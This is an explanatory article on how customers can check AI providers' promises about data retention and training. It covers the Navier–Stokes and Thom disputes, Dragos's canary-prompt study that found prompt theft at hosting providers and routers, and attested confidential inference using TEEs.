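# Verifying remotely that an AI provider did not train on or retain your data

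## What do AI providers promise about customer data, and why is it hard to check?

An AI provider is a company that runs an AI model and handles its customers' data, including their prompts, uploaded files and the model's answers. Providers publish terms that limit what they may do with this data, and businesses, hospitals and researchers rely on those terms when they put confidential work into a chatbot or coding tool. Customers have no access to the provider's machines, so they mostly take the terms on trust. Remote verification covers methods that customers, or people acting for them, could use to check these promises from outside. Some methods use cryptography or special processors, and others use statistical tests of how a model behaves.

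### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The problem drew wide attention in September 2026, when OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids can break down. The proof resolved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), an unreleased internal model found the proof in about 88 hours, using roughly 10,000 coordinated agents.

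Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, an OpenAI rival, had been working on closely related equations. They had used several AI models and had put their unpublished drafts into one of them, OpenAI's coding tool Codex. Buckmaster asked OpenAI staff whether the company had trained the new model on their Codex sessions or given it access to them. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that he was told the model did not look up user data. When he asked again about training, he got no answer. He also wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used the data and that he was not accusing anyone.

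OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen any of the pair's work before its release, or that anyone had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. But it conceded that it could not rule out the possibility, which it thought unlikely, that "de-identified data" (data stripped of names and account details) from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. The denial and the admission can both be true, because agents can solve a problem without opening anyone's files while running on a model previously trained on usage data.

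A day later OpenAI went further, telling the New York Times that Buckmaster's Codex prompts "over the last two months" could not possibly have influenced the system, including through training, according to a statement quoted in Smithsonian Magazine. That period includes mid-August, when the pair reached their main result, but the quoted sentence does not cover Buckmaster's earlier prompts or any of Alpöge's. Conversations may take more than two months to reach a training set, in which case OpenAI could be certain without looking at anyone's account. This is a guess, and outsiders cannot test it from the quoted statement.

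The similarity between the two teams' work is weak evidence of copying. Quanta Magazine notes that both relied heavily on earlier public research by the mathematician Diego Córdoba. OpenAI says that its proofs differ significantly from the pair's, and that the two sides proved different theorems about the simpler Euler equations. It also offered to show the pair its prompts, but these would not show what data the model was trained on. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) found no evidence that the model was trained on private work.

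Andreas Thom, a group theorist at TU Dresden, made a similar complaint the same week. On 1 August OpenAI had announced that its model Astra had settled ten open problems, one of them by constructing the first known non-sofic group, an algebraic object that finite permutations cannot approximate. Thom and a colleague had spent months discussing related mathematics with ChatGPT. According to Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026), he asked two OpenAI researchers whether those exchanges had entered the training data and whether Astra could access them while working on the proof. Thom quotes a one-line reply saying that this did not happen. He came to think that it answered only his question about direct access. He had switched off model training in his account on 29 June, but users cannot audit that setting, and it does not show what happened to earlier chats.

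Thom was surprised that Astra chose the route he had taken with his collaborator Gabor Kun, because most researchers favoured a different one. This also has an innocent explanation, since OpenAI acknowledged that its result drew heavily on earlier work by Thom and Kun. Thom has not claimed to have proof. He has asked OpenAI to disclose the basis for its denial, but the company had not publicly responded by 10 September.

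### Four different promises

Buckmaster and Thom both asked about training and felt that they had received an answer about access. This is an easy confusion, because customers tend to hear four promises as one, although a company can keep any one of them and break another. The promises are that the provider stores nothing, that no employee can read the content, that no model trains on it, and that the provider deletes it on request.

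Data storage is the area where providers' terms differ most from their reputation. Under the standard terms for OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software calls its models, OpenAI may by default keep prompts and responses in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer where the law requires it or where it is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. Customers who want stricter limits must apply for zero data retention (ZDR), a commitment not to store prompts and responses once the provider has processed a request. OpenAI approves applicants individually, and ZDR is not available for personal ChatGPT subscriptions, including paid ones.

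Even with ZDR switched on, "zero" has exceptions, which OpenAI lists in its documentation:

| Feature | What OpenAI may still hold under ZDR |
|---|---|
| Prompt caching | Encrypted intermediate results of the model's computation, on the local machine, for up to 24 hours |
| Requests that run in the background | Response data on disk, for roughly 10 minutes |
| Audio replies | The audio output, for 1 hour |
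| Saved conversations, uploaded files, fine-tuning jobs | Content until the customer deletes it, because these features are not eligible for ZDR |
| Images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material | The image, for manual review |

Most of these exceptions have ordinary engineering reasons. A cache avoids processing the same long prompt twice, and a fine-tuning job needs stored files to train on. But the exceptions make verification harder, because finding a copy of a prompt on an OpenAI machine three hours after sending it would not alone prove that the company had broken its promise.

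Anthropic, by contrast, has begun requiring data retention for its strongest models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reported in August 2026 that business customers must accept 30 days of retention to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular but called it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". The reasoning is that someone planning a cyberattack can ask about a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another, and a filter that checks each request separately will pass both. OpenAI agrees that attacks can span requests, but proposes to detect them with Private Safety Processing, an automated monitoring system designed to keep content from its staff.

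OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) states that the company's personnel cannot review ZDR customers' content, with one exception in a footnote. Because the law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, it keeps flagged images and has people look at them. More broadly, its API terms let OpenAI, after written notice, make a model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI may then retain content that its classifiers flag as a likely violation and have people read it.

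OpenAI's policy on training depends on the type of account. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes in companies' terms, found OpenAI's wording unchanged in July 2026: the company does not train on data from the API or from its business, healthcare and education products unless the customer opts in. OpenAI may train on content from personal ChatGPT and Codex accounts until the user opts out. Whether OpenAI's rules allowed it to train on Buckmaster's drafts therefore depends on the type of account he used and its settings.

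Deletion is the weakest of the four in practice, because it usually starts late. OpenAI removes objects created through its older Assistants API 30 days after the customer deletes them, and keeps them indefinitely if the customer never does. A court can also override a promise to delete. Willison reported in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that a judge ordered OpenAI in 2025 to preserve even temporary chats. Erasing a stored file also doesn't change a model that has already been trained on it.

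The promises not to store data and not to train on it overlap. Training on a conversation normally happens well after it ends, so the provider has to store the text in the meantime. A customer who could verify the storage promise would therefore also have verified most of the training promise. Verifying the training promise would not verify the storage promise, because a provider may keep data for years without ever training on it.

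### Claims about everything a provider does

Each promise has the logical form of a universal negative. Write $D$ for the customer's data, $R$ for the set of all training runs the provider ever carries out, and $T(r)$ for the data that goes into run $r$. The promise not to train is then

$$\forall r \in R,\ \forall x \in D:\quad x \notin T(r).$$

A single run that used one item of the customer's data would refute the statement. To confirm it, someone would have to check every run in $R$, and the customer has no list of them. The same applies to the storage promise, where someone would have to check every disk, backup and log, and to the promise about staff, where they would have to check every employee and contractor who has a password.

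The Navier–Stokes case shows that $R$ can extend well beyond what customers see. The model that found the proof was not on sale. OpenAI began training it on 28 August, was still training it when it announced the result, and switched its agents to a newer version partway through the effort. If Buckmaster had tested every public OpenAI model that week for traces of his drafts and found none, he would have learned nothing about the model he was asking about.

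Published documentation does not let customers check these promises either. European law requires a public account of training data, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* describes the datasets only by category. A mathematician cannot use it to find out whether the training data included a particular conversation from June.

### Careless, breached and deceitful providers

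How much a customer can rely on a test that finds no violation depends on the kind of failure they are worried about. A careless provider intends to keep its promise but breaks it by accident, for example when an engineer leaves a debugging log on or a script copies the wrong folder into a training set. Nobody at the company is trying to hide the mistake, and often nobody knows about it.

A breach can expose customer data even if every employee keeps the provider's promises, and the provider's own records may not show where the data went. In May 2026, a compromise of the software library TanStack affected two OpenAI employees' devices, and the intruders took a limited set of credentials from code repositories, according to NTD's *OpenAI Says No User Data Breached After Security Issue With Open-Source Library*. OpenAI found no evidence that the intruders had reached its production systems.

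A deceitful provider breaks its promise on purpose and controls what outsiders see. It can show an inspector a server with no customer data while another server keeps copies, or hand over complete records of some training runs and omit others. No public evidence shows that OpenAI did this in the disputes above. But a verification method that works only if the provider is honest adds little to the provider's promise, so any scheme should be judged by whether it works against a deceitful provider.

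Suppose each test independently has probability $p$ of exposing a careless provider's error. The chance that an existing error escapes all $n$ tests is then $(1-p)^n$. With $p = 0.1$ and 30 tests, that is about 4%, so 30 clean results give decent reassurance. But if a deceitful provider recognises the tests and handles them separately, $p$ falls to zero and the same 30 results give no reassurance.

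### Raw data and derived data

Raw data is what the customer sent and what the model answered, word for word. Derived data is anything the provider makes from it, such as summaries, paraphrases, synthetic examples, labels, or reward signals (scores used to train a model to prefer some answers over others).

A provider can train on a customer's idea without using the customer's words. For example, a researcher might work out an unusual proof technique with a chatbot. The provider could then strip the account name from the conversation, use a classifier to mark the exchange as a success, have a second model rewrite it as practice problems with solutions, and train its next model on those. The training set would contain the technique but none of the researcher's sentences, and the company could truthfully say that no employee ever opened the conversation. There is no evidence that this happened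 to Buckmaster or Thom, but OpenAI's first statement did not rule out this kind of route.

OIPC BC, the privacy regulator of British Columbia, reports that OpenAI said it separated users' conversations from their accounts before training the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on them, and ran a filter to remove certain kinds of identifying information. These steps protect a person's identity but were not meant to protect their ideas. InternetUA's *Математик Андреас Том просить OpenAI довести, що вона не використала його роботу* (2026) summarises posts in which Thom makes this objection, saying that removing the name leaves the intellectual content of a mathematical idea in place.

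OpenAI's API documentation distinguishes "customer content", such as prompts and responses, from metadata derived from it, such as classifier outputs. The zero data retention (ZDR) commitment to keep material out of the abuse-monitoring logs applies to customer content, so a customer who cares about derived data has to ask about it separately. Verifying what happens to derived data is also harder, because there is no fixed string of text to look for.

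### Terms for what follows

A language model consists of weights, often many billions of numbers that together determine how it responds. The weights change only during training, not when the model answers a prompt. In each training step, the provider's software takes a small batch of examples, measures the model's prediction error, called the loss, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. For text, the loss is usually the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each word or word fragment that actually came next, so the loss is low when those probabilities are high. Models tend to have a lower loss on text they trained on, and several statistical tests exploit this. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. When OpenAI moved its agents to a "further trained version" of its model, it moved them to a later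 checkpoint.

Cryptography provides two tools, hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint that a fixed procedure computes from a file of any size. Changing even one comma in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct two files with the same hash. A provider that publishes a dataset's hash therefore can't later pass off a different dataset as the original. Hashes can't be used to spot paraphrases, though, because any change in wording changes the hash. A digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key signed a statement and that nobody has altered it since. Only the holder can produce the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. The check doesn't show whether the statement is true.

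The false positive rate of a test is the probability that it indicates use of the data when the provider did not use the data. If 1,000 customers of an honest provider each run a test with a 1% false positive rate, about ten will wrongly conclude that the provider trained on their files. A test used to support an accusation needs a much lower false positive rate, measured on data that was certainly not used to train the model.

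## Can outside tests catch a provider keeping or leaking prompts?

One clear violation is enough to refute a provider's promise. Security researchers look for violations by planting canaries, unique, randomly chosen items whose later use reveals where the data went. From July to November 2026, a team at the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos, led by chief research officer HD Moore, sent about two million prompts containing canaries to widely used AI services. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reported breaches at three providers, theft of prompts, and services that ignored zero data retention (ZDR) settings.

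### One secret per prompt

The team planted web links, hostnames, passwords and keys for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, in its prompts (Cornelißen, 2026, *Dragos*). The AWS keys worked, but they opened only empty accounts that recorded every attempt to use them. Each secret appeared in exactly one request (McDaniel, 2026, *Dragos Canary Study*), so when someone later opened a link or tried a key, the team could look up which prompt had carried it and which model, route and privacy setting that prompt had used.

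Someone is very unlikely to guess a canary by luck. If each canary contains 128 random bits, there are about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possibilities, and someone who made $10^{18}$ guesses against two million canaries would have about a $6 \times 10^{-15}$ chance of hitting one. A leak on the tester's side, for example through a compromised laptop, is a more likely source of error. A careful tester can control for this by creating some canaries in the same way and never sending them, since the AI provider is not to blame if someone uses one of those.

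A canary identifies the request that leaked, but several companies may have handled that request. Many customers use a router, a service that offers many models through one account and forwards each prompt to a company that runs the chosen model. Some routers forward prompts to other routers, or to a marketplace that sends them to the cheapest seller. Every company in the chain can read the whole prompt and the answer.

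Moore's team therefore mapped the routes too, using a method he called "something like traceroute for AI inference". Traceroute is a standard tool that lists the machines a message passes through on the internet. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* describes two techniques. The team put an image link in each request, so any system that fetched the image revealed its network address and the time. It also sent slightly broken requests. Each router wrapped the next company's error message inside its own, and the nested messages revealed the chain. The team traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred included a system the team could not identify.

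Comparing routes helps locate a leak. If links sent to one model get opened no matter which router carried them, the routers are probably not the source. If links get opened only when sent through one router, across many models, that router is suspect.

### Thefts at companies that run models

The three breaches were at hosting providers, the companies whose machines run the models. The earliest began in mid-July, and none of the providers knew about their breach until Dragos contacted them.

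In the largest case, Moore's team sent a couple of hundred AWS keys to one provider during a few short windows in late October, and attackers stole every request from those windows. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that the attackers tested some of the keys within hours, searched the accounts for files and more passwords, and tried to add their own users so they could get back in later. In all, they made tens of thousands of calls to AWS. Someone also used keys from two of the providers together on a single rented server, which suggests that one attacker had broken into both.

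Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attacker was copying traffic where it entered the provider's systems. KBY Technologies cautions that this is an interpretation, not a confirmed cause. If Dragos is right, a retention setting could not have protected those requests, because the attacker took them before the setting had any effect. In the other two breaches, the attackers took requests that included some the team had marked ZDR.

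*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dragos concluded the attackers had almost certainly copied real customers' prompts too, because those prompts passed through the same systems as the planted secrets. The planted secrets showed that prompts had leaked, but not whether the providers themselves stored anything.

### Routers and resellers

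Other leaks came from the sellers themselves, without a break-in. On one marketplace, sellers offered models at the lowest prices, turned on logging and kept the prompts they received. They appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One, using a Mac in France, took the passwords from two prompts and tried to log in with them by hand. The same machine then tested several planted AWS keys.

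Dragos had sent one of those keys through a different router that was supposedly unrelated to the marketplace. The key's appearance on the Mac showed that the router's operator had been passing some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. The operator has since told Dragos that it has stopped. The team also found a seller that added about 1,000 hidden tokens (words or word fragments) to every prompt, so a company between the customer and the AI provider can change a prompt as well as read it.

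Customers who buy directly from the company running the model avoid these risks, but they are still exposed to a breach at that company and to whatever it does with their prompts.

### The lab that opened customers' links

Between July and October, systems at a Chinese AI lab that Moore's post did not name opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts Dragos sent to the lab's models. The share was about two-thirds for requests marked ZDR or "no data collection", so the privacy settings don't seem to have reduced the fetching. The same automated visitor also opened links in prompts sent to US companies that resell the lab's models. McDaniel adds that it appeared regardless of which router carried the request, which points to the lab rather than an intermediary.

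The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Dragos identified the lab as MiniMax. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) summarises the explanation MiniMax published on 24 November. A security monitoring system had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, including ones marked ZDR. It had stored the addresses in its logs and automatically visited some of them. MiniMax said it had switched the mechanism off on the forwarding paths it had confirmed and deleted the recorded addresses. It also said that, apart from the visits, it had found no sign in the requests it checked that anyone outside had received prompts or answers.

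Even if this innocent explanation is true, the company stored part of the content of ZDR requests. A web address can be confidential, since anyone with a private sharing link can often open the document.

The monitoring system also leaves some of the evidence unsettled. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent a prompt containing a secret link, someone posted the link in a chat on the Chinese workplace app Feishu. Three desktops and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Apart from the prompt itself, Dragos had shown the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so The Hacker News infers that whoever posted it was reading a stored copy of the full prompt. But they could also have found it in a security log that held complete links. The monitoring system less naturally explains why a program on a different company's cloud tried to copy private code repositories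 mentioned in the prompts, and did so only for prompts sent to this lab's models.

### OpenRouter's response

On 22 November OpenRouter, a large router, announced that it had removed three providers and withdrawn ZDR eligibility from 125 endpoints, the addresses through which providers offer particular models. According to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), the researchers had flagged some of the 125, and OpenRouter included others as a precaution. The company notified all potentially affected customers and said the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

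The announcement links to notices from three providers: Novita, Phala and Together. Novita's notice is about requests to MiniMax models, and Together's is about leaked prompts from June and July. These are not necessarily the three breached companies. Dragos has not named the providers it found breached, OpenRouter has not named the ones it removed, and neither has said whether the two groups are the same. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax models, told its customers to treat any secret they had sent to three of those models as exposed.

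OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's method to run its own regular checks, and is looking for providers that forward requests to third parties. A provider must pass validation before its endpoint regains zero data retention (ZDR) eligibility. OpenRouter's customers can already restrict a request to ZDR endpoints, but that setting only determines which companies OpenRouter sends the prompt to, not what they do with it.

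### Processing, storage and theft

A visit to a secret link in a prompt may have a more ordinary explanation than theft. The provider's software may have opened the link while handling the request, perhaps to fetch a page for the model or check for malware. Or the provider may have kept some or all of the prompt and returned to it later.

The delay before the visit helps to tell these apart. Suppose a provider finishes with a request at time $t_0$ and someone uses the canary at time $t_1$. Somebody must then have kept a copy of the secret for at least $t_1 - t_0$. A delay of two seconds fits ordinary processing, while a delay of two weeks requires storage somewhere. Dragos's results span a wide range:

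| Delay | What happened | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Hours, in some cases | Attackers tested stolen AWS keys | Theft, because of what they did with the keys |
| 40 to 130 hours | Test links sent to MiniMax models received visits | Someone kept at least the links for days |
| 24 days | Someone posted a link into a Feishu chat | Someone kept the complete link for over three weeks |
| More than two months | A large US provider's crawler was still visiting a link | The provider kept the link, though not necessarily the prompt |

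*OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (송, 2026) reports the figure of 40 to 130 hours from OpenRouter's warning to its users. A check meant to block a dangerous link before the model answers would have to happen much sooner. A system that processes old logs in batches could produce a delay that long, which is consistent with MiniMax's explanation.

The crawler case looks less serious than the delay suggests, because Dragos had sent that link once, to the provider's search endpoint. A search service has an obvious reason to fetch pages and queue them for later visits.

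A short delay does not rule out theft, because a thief's software could try a stolen key as soon as it arrives. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a separate trap, in which decoy servers held files of fake cloud credentials. The alarm went off when a thief used one of the credentials in AWS, not when someone visited a link. The type of canary and the behaviour that follows are better evidence of theft than speed. Automated software opens links all the time, and some security tools may test whether an exposed key works, but there is no reason for either to search an account for more passwords or create new users in it.

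Whether storing data breaks a provider's promise depends on its terms. If the terms disclose that logs are kept for 30 days, the provider could store a link for 24 days without violating them. Under zero data retention (ZDR) terms, storing it that long would be a violation unless a specific exception allowed it.

### What silence shows

Now suppose that a customer plants 1,000 canaries and nobody ever uses one. Let $p$ be the share of prompts that lead to visible misuse, meaning that someone opens the link or tries the key. If the canaries are independent, the chance of complete silence is $(1-p)^{1000}$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

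$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003.$$

The customer can therefore say with 95% confidence that visible misuse affects no more than about 0.3% of prompts. For a business that sends a million prompts, that could still mean as many as about 3,000 incidents.

The assumption that canaries leak independently also matters. The October attackers took everything during certain windows, so canaries sent close together would all have been stolen or all been missed. If a thief copies all traffic for one six-hour period in a 30-day month, a customer who sends 1,000 canaries in a single randomly chosen minute has less than a 1% chance of hitting that period. A customer who sends one canary an hour, or 720 over the month, is certain to have several copied.

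The bound is weakest for secret storage. Let $m$ be the share of prompts that someone copies and $a$ the chance that whoever holds a copied canary visibly acts on it. Then $p = m \times a$, and a test in which no canary is triggered limits only this product. If holders act on one copy in ten, $m$ could be as high as 3%. If they act on one in a hundred, it could be as high as 30%. If they never act, even a million canaries would not reveal that someone was keeping every prompt.

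For some uses that customers worry about, $a$ is probably close to zero. Citing leaked documents, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models, and someone doing that job has no reason to try an AWS key. Training software doesn't need to open links either, so detecting training requires a different canary that a model can memorise. Servers that prove which software they are running could limit storage directly, without waiting for someone to use a canary.

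A dishonest provider can also deliberately lower $a$. Now that Dragos has published its method and OpenRouter plans to use it routinely, a company that wants to keep prompts knows not to open the links or use the keys in them.

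## How can a customer check what software a remote server is running?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates and encrypts a running program, which should prevent the machine's operator from reading or altering it. Remote attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, that lets a remote customer check which software the machine has loaded. Together they address the case that canaries miss, in which a provider secretly keeps prompts but never acts on them. Before sending a prompt, the customer checks that the server is running a program that does not keep prompts, then encrypts the prompt so that only that program can read it. Companies sell this as "private inference" or "confidential inference", where inference means running a trained model to answer a prompt.

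### Memory that the operator cannot read

Ordinary encryption protects a prompt on its way to the server and in storage, but not while the model is processing it, because the model needs the actual text. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, notes that methods for computing on encrypted data are still too slow for large models. On a normal server, the prompt therefore sits unencrypted in memory, where an administrator can copy it.

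In a TEE, the processor encrypts data before sending it to the memory chips and decrypts it only when the program needs it, as RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes. The operating system never receives the key, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only encrypted data. The hardware also disables debugging tools that would let someone pause the program and inspect it. Most of the AI systems below use Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). The operator can still turn the virtual machine off but should not be able to see the data inside it.

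### The signed report

Even when a program is isolated, the customer has to know which program it is, because it could be one that sends every prompt to the provider's archive.

As the protected machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it, beginning with the firmware and ending with the program that serves the model. It combines the hashes in a register that later software can add to but not overwrite. If the register holds $m_i$ and the next piece of software is $s_{i+1}$, the new value is

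$$m_{i+1} = H\big(m_i \,\|\, H(s_{i+1})\big),$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two strings end to end. The final value is the measurement. A change to any component gives a different measurement, and a program that loads later cannot remove the trace of an earlier one. Real systems use several such registers, but they work in the same way.

The customer's software now asks the server for a report of its measurement. A dishonest server could replay a report it recorded before someone swapped the software. To prevent this, the customer's software sends a fresh random number $n$, called a nonce, which the new report must contain. If $n$ has 256 random bits, the chance that any given old report contains $n$ is $2^{-256}$.

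The program inside the TEE also creates a pair of encryption keys. It keeps the private key in protected memory and puts a hash of the public key, $PK$, into the report. The processor then signs everything together:

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{\text{chip}}\big(m,\ n,\ H(PK)\big).$$

The customer does not know this chip's signing key, so the chip maker issues a certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to a genuine processor. The maker may sign this certificate with an intermediate key, certify that key with another, and so on up to a root key whose public half it publishes. The customer's software follows this chain of signatures from the report up to the root. It accepts the server only if the chain is valid, $n$ is the number it sent, $m$ is on its list of approved measurements, and the hash matches the public key it received.

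The customer checks the certificate chain because otherwise anyone could make up a report and sign it with their own key. The hash of the public key protects against a machine between the customer and the server, which could otherwise pass along a genuine TEE's report, substitute its own public key, and read everything the customer then encrypted.

### Extending the chain to the GPU

Large models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate chips with their own memory. A TEE on the main processor would do little to protect a prompt that is then sent to an unprotected GPU.

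NVIDIA has built TEE features into its data-centre GPUs since the H100. In confidential mode, the GPU sets aside a region of its memory behind hardware firewalls that block the rest of the machine, according to Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025). The TEE on the main processor encrypts data before sending it to the GPU, which decrypts it. GPUs that share one large model also encrypt the traffic between them. The GPU also disables its performance-profiling tools, since these could reveal what it is processing.

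The GPU produces its own signed evidence, with a certificate chain that leads to NVIDIA. In the system Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes, this evidence covers the GPU's firmware and driver, and shows that confidential mode is on and debugging is off. The customer therefore relies on NVIDIA for the GPU and on either Intel or AMD for the main processor.

Attestation can also protect the model's owner. Red Hat describes an arrangement in which the model's weights arrive encrypted, and the owner releases the key only after checking the attestation. An AI lab can then run its model in someone else's data centre without trusting the operator with the weights. The weights can also stay secret from the customer, because the model can't save a prompt unless the serving program gives it a tool for doing so.

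### Someone has to read the code

A measurement is a string of digits, so it does not show what the program does. If a server reports the value its provider has announced as approved, the customer learns only that the server runs the approved program. The attestation will still pass if that program logs every prompt. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists "payload logging by the application itself" among the things its technology does not protect against.

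Someone has to read the program and then show that the measurement, which is a hash, belongs to the program they read. Publishing the source code allows the first step but isn't enough for the second, because two people who compile the same source code often get slightly different files. Compilers may insert details such as the date or a folder name, and any difference changes the hash. A reproducible build removes these variations, so anyone can compile the published code, compute the measurement and compare it with the one the server reports. If the two match, the server loaded the published code.

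NVIDIA's document treats this as optional in many business settings, where the parties can agree on signed software and measured builds without reviewing each other's source. It adds that high-assurance deployments may still need source review or evidence of a reproducible build, especially where code handles customer payloads. Verifying a zero data retention (ZDR) promise is such a case, because it depends on what the code does with the payload.

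A provider could still publish clean code for researchers and run something else for one customer it wanted to spy on. This would work if the provider could add a second measurement to that customer's approved list without anyone noticing. Public append-only logs make such an addition much harder to hide. The log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains, which depends on every entry. To prove that one entry is in a log of $N$ entries, the operator needs to supply only about $\log_2 N$ hashes, or 20 for a million entries. A similar short proof shows that today's log contains everything in yesterday's.

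If the customer's software rejects any measurement that is missing from the public log, a provider that wants to run a spying program must list it there first. The provider can still do this, but the entry remains for anyone to question. This only works if people watch the log and everyone sees the same version of it.

In practice, few people review the code. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) surveys smaller companies that sell TEE-based access to AI models. Miller, a volunteer auditor, knows of only one professional audit of their software, zkSecurity's 2025 review of dstack, a component that several of the companies share. Volunteers do most of the other reviews. One app company, teemoon, has reviewed every software image that the provider NEAR AI has released since July, which came to dozens by November. Every update has a new measurement, so a customer can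 learn little about a changed part from a review of an earlier version.

### One prompt from sending to deletion

Suppose a hospital sends a patient's notes to a model in Model Vault Encrypted, Cohere's service for businesses, on a server with an AMD processor. Cohere supplies a proxy, a small program that runs on the hospital's own machines and does most of the checking.

1. The proxy downloads the list of approved measurements. It checks that the list carries a valid signature tying it to the official release process and a public log.
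2. The proxy sends the server a nonce. The server returns its evidence for the main processor and the GPU, along with a public key. The proxy checks AMD's certificate chain, its own nonce, the security settings, the measurements and the link between the report and the key. It asks NVIDIA's attestation service to compare the GPU's measurements with NVIDIA's reference values. If anything fails, it refuses the connection.
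3. The proxy encrypts the notes with the attested public key and sends them. Cohere's network equipment forwards them to a server without being able to read them, so the hospital does not need to check that equipment.
4. The program in the TEE decrypts the notes. The hospital makes no new check here, because step 2 showed that the private key belongs to the attested environment.
5. The main processor passes the notes to the GPU over the encrypted connection, and the model writes an answer. The GPU evidence from step 2 covers this stage.
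6. The TEE encrypts the answer and the proxy decrypts it. Each response comes with an attestation certificate that the hospital's software can check and keep.
7. The serving program discards the notes and the answer. No signature covers this event. The hospital relies on someone having read the code and found that it does not write the notes to a disk, a log or the network.

Deletion is the step with the least direct evidence. To check it, a reader would have to look for things such as prompt caches. Anything left in protected memory should stay encrypted, and its key is temporary.

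With an Intel processor, step 2 uses Intel's attestation service, which examines the main evidence and issues a signed token, valid for a few minutes, that the proxy then checks. The hospital has less to verify but relies on Intel's check as well as its chip. The customer can separately request Intel's proof that the service is running unmodified code. In either case, the proxy needs as much scrutiny as the server, because Cohere wrote it and it handles the notes before they are encrypted.

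If all the checks pass and the code is sound, the hospital has good evidence about whether that request was stored and whether staff could access it, and so indirect evidence about whether it was used for training.

### What outsiders can inspect

Outsiders can examine a great deal of Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* presented the design in 2024. In a passage quoted by 9to5Mac, Apple promised to publish the software image of every production build, including the operating system, and to list its measurements in a log. Apple devices send data to a server only after checking that it is running publicly listed software. For most of the system, researchers get compiled programs, which are harder to read than source code. But they don't need a reproducible build, because they can compare the image itself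 with the logged measurement.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute first ran only on Apple's own chips in its own data centres. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a version in Google's cloud that uses NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors and a Google security chip called Titan. Apple says its requirements have not changed. They include "stateless computation", meaning no data from a request should remain after it is completed, and "non-targetability", meaning an attacker should be unable to single out a particular user's data. Google Cloud says it worked with Apple on open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders could inspect that software too.

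Cohere's documentation goes further than Apple does on source code, describing the server image, its security policy and the serving program as open source and reproducibly built. This seems to be recent. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reported that when the service launched on 16 September 2026, Cohere was still planning to open-source the full serving software. A cautious customer would have someone rebuild the software and compare the measurements, which the design is supposed to allow.

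Google's Private AI Compute gives outsiders much less to inspect. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper that proposes an open alternative, calls the system's assurances difficult to verify because the code is closed and Google provides no compiled program to examine. An attestation can still show that a server runs the software Google approved. But outsiders cannot check what that software does, so they have to trust Google about whether it retains data.

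Meta runs a comparable service, Private Processing, for AI features in WhatsApp. The essay *private ai clouds are the future of inference* says that Meta's, Apple's and Google's systems are already in production, but warns that none gives the same guarantee as end-to-end encryption. Users still have to trust the chip maker, outside network operators and the systems that monitor for abuse, among others. This matters for WhatsApp because its ordinary messages are end-to-end encrypted, so only the people in a chat can read them, while a cloud AI feature needs a server that can read them too.

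The paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic describes a design, and *OpenPcc* notes that the paper came with no deployable system. The paper says that customers would benefit from being able to verify the program and trace their data through it, to confirm that the program does not save or log the data, but it classes this ability as optional. It acknowledges that without this ability, customers have to trust the model's owner explicitly. A lab could therefore follow the paper's core design and keep its cloud supplier from reading prompts, but still give customers no way to check what the lab itself does with those prompts.

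Other companies have released code that anyone can study or run. For example, TikTok open-sourced its Private Verifiable Compute system in December 2025, according to *Private AI* (Sun and Guzzo, 2026).

### Which models are available this way

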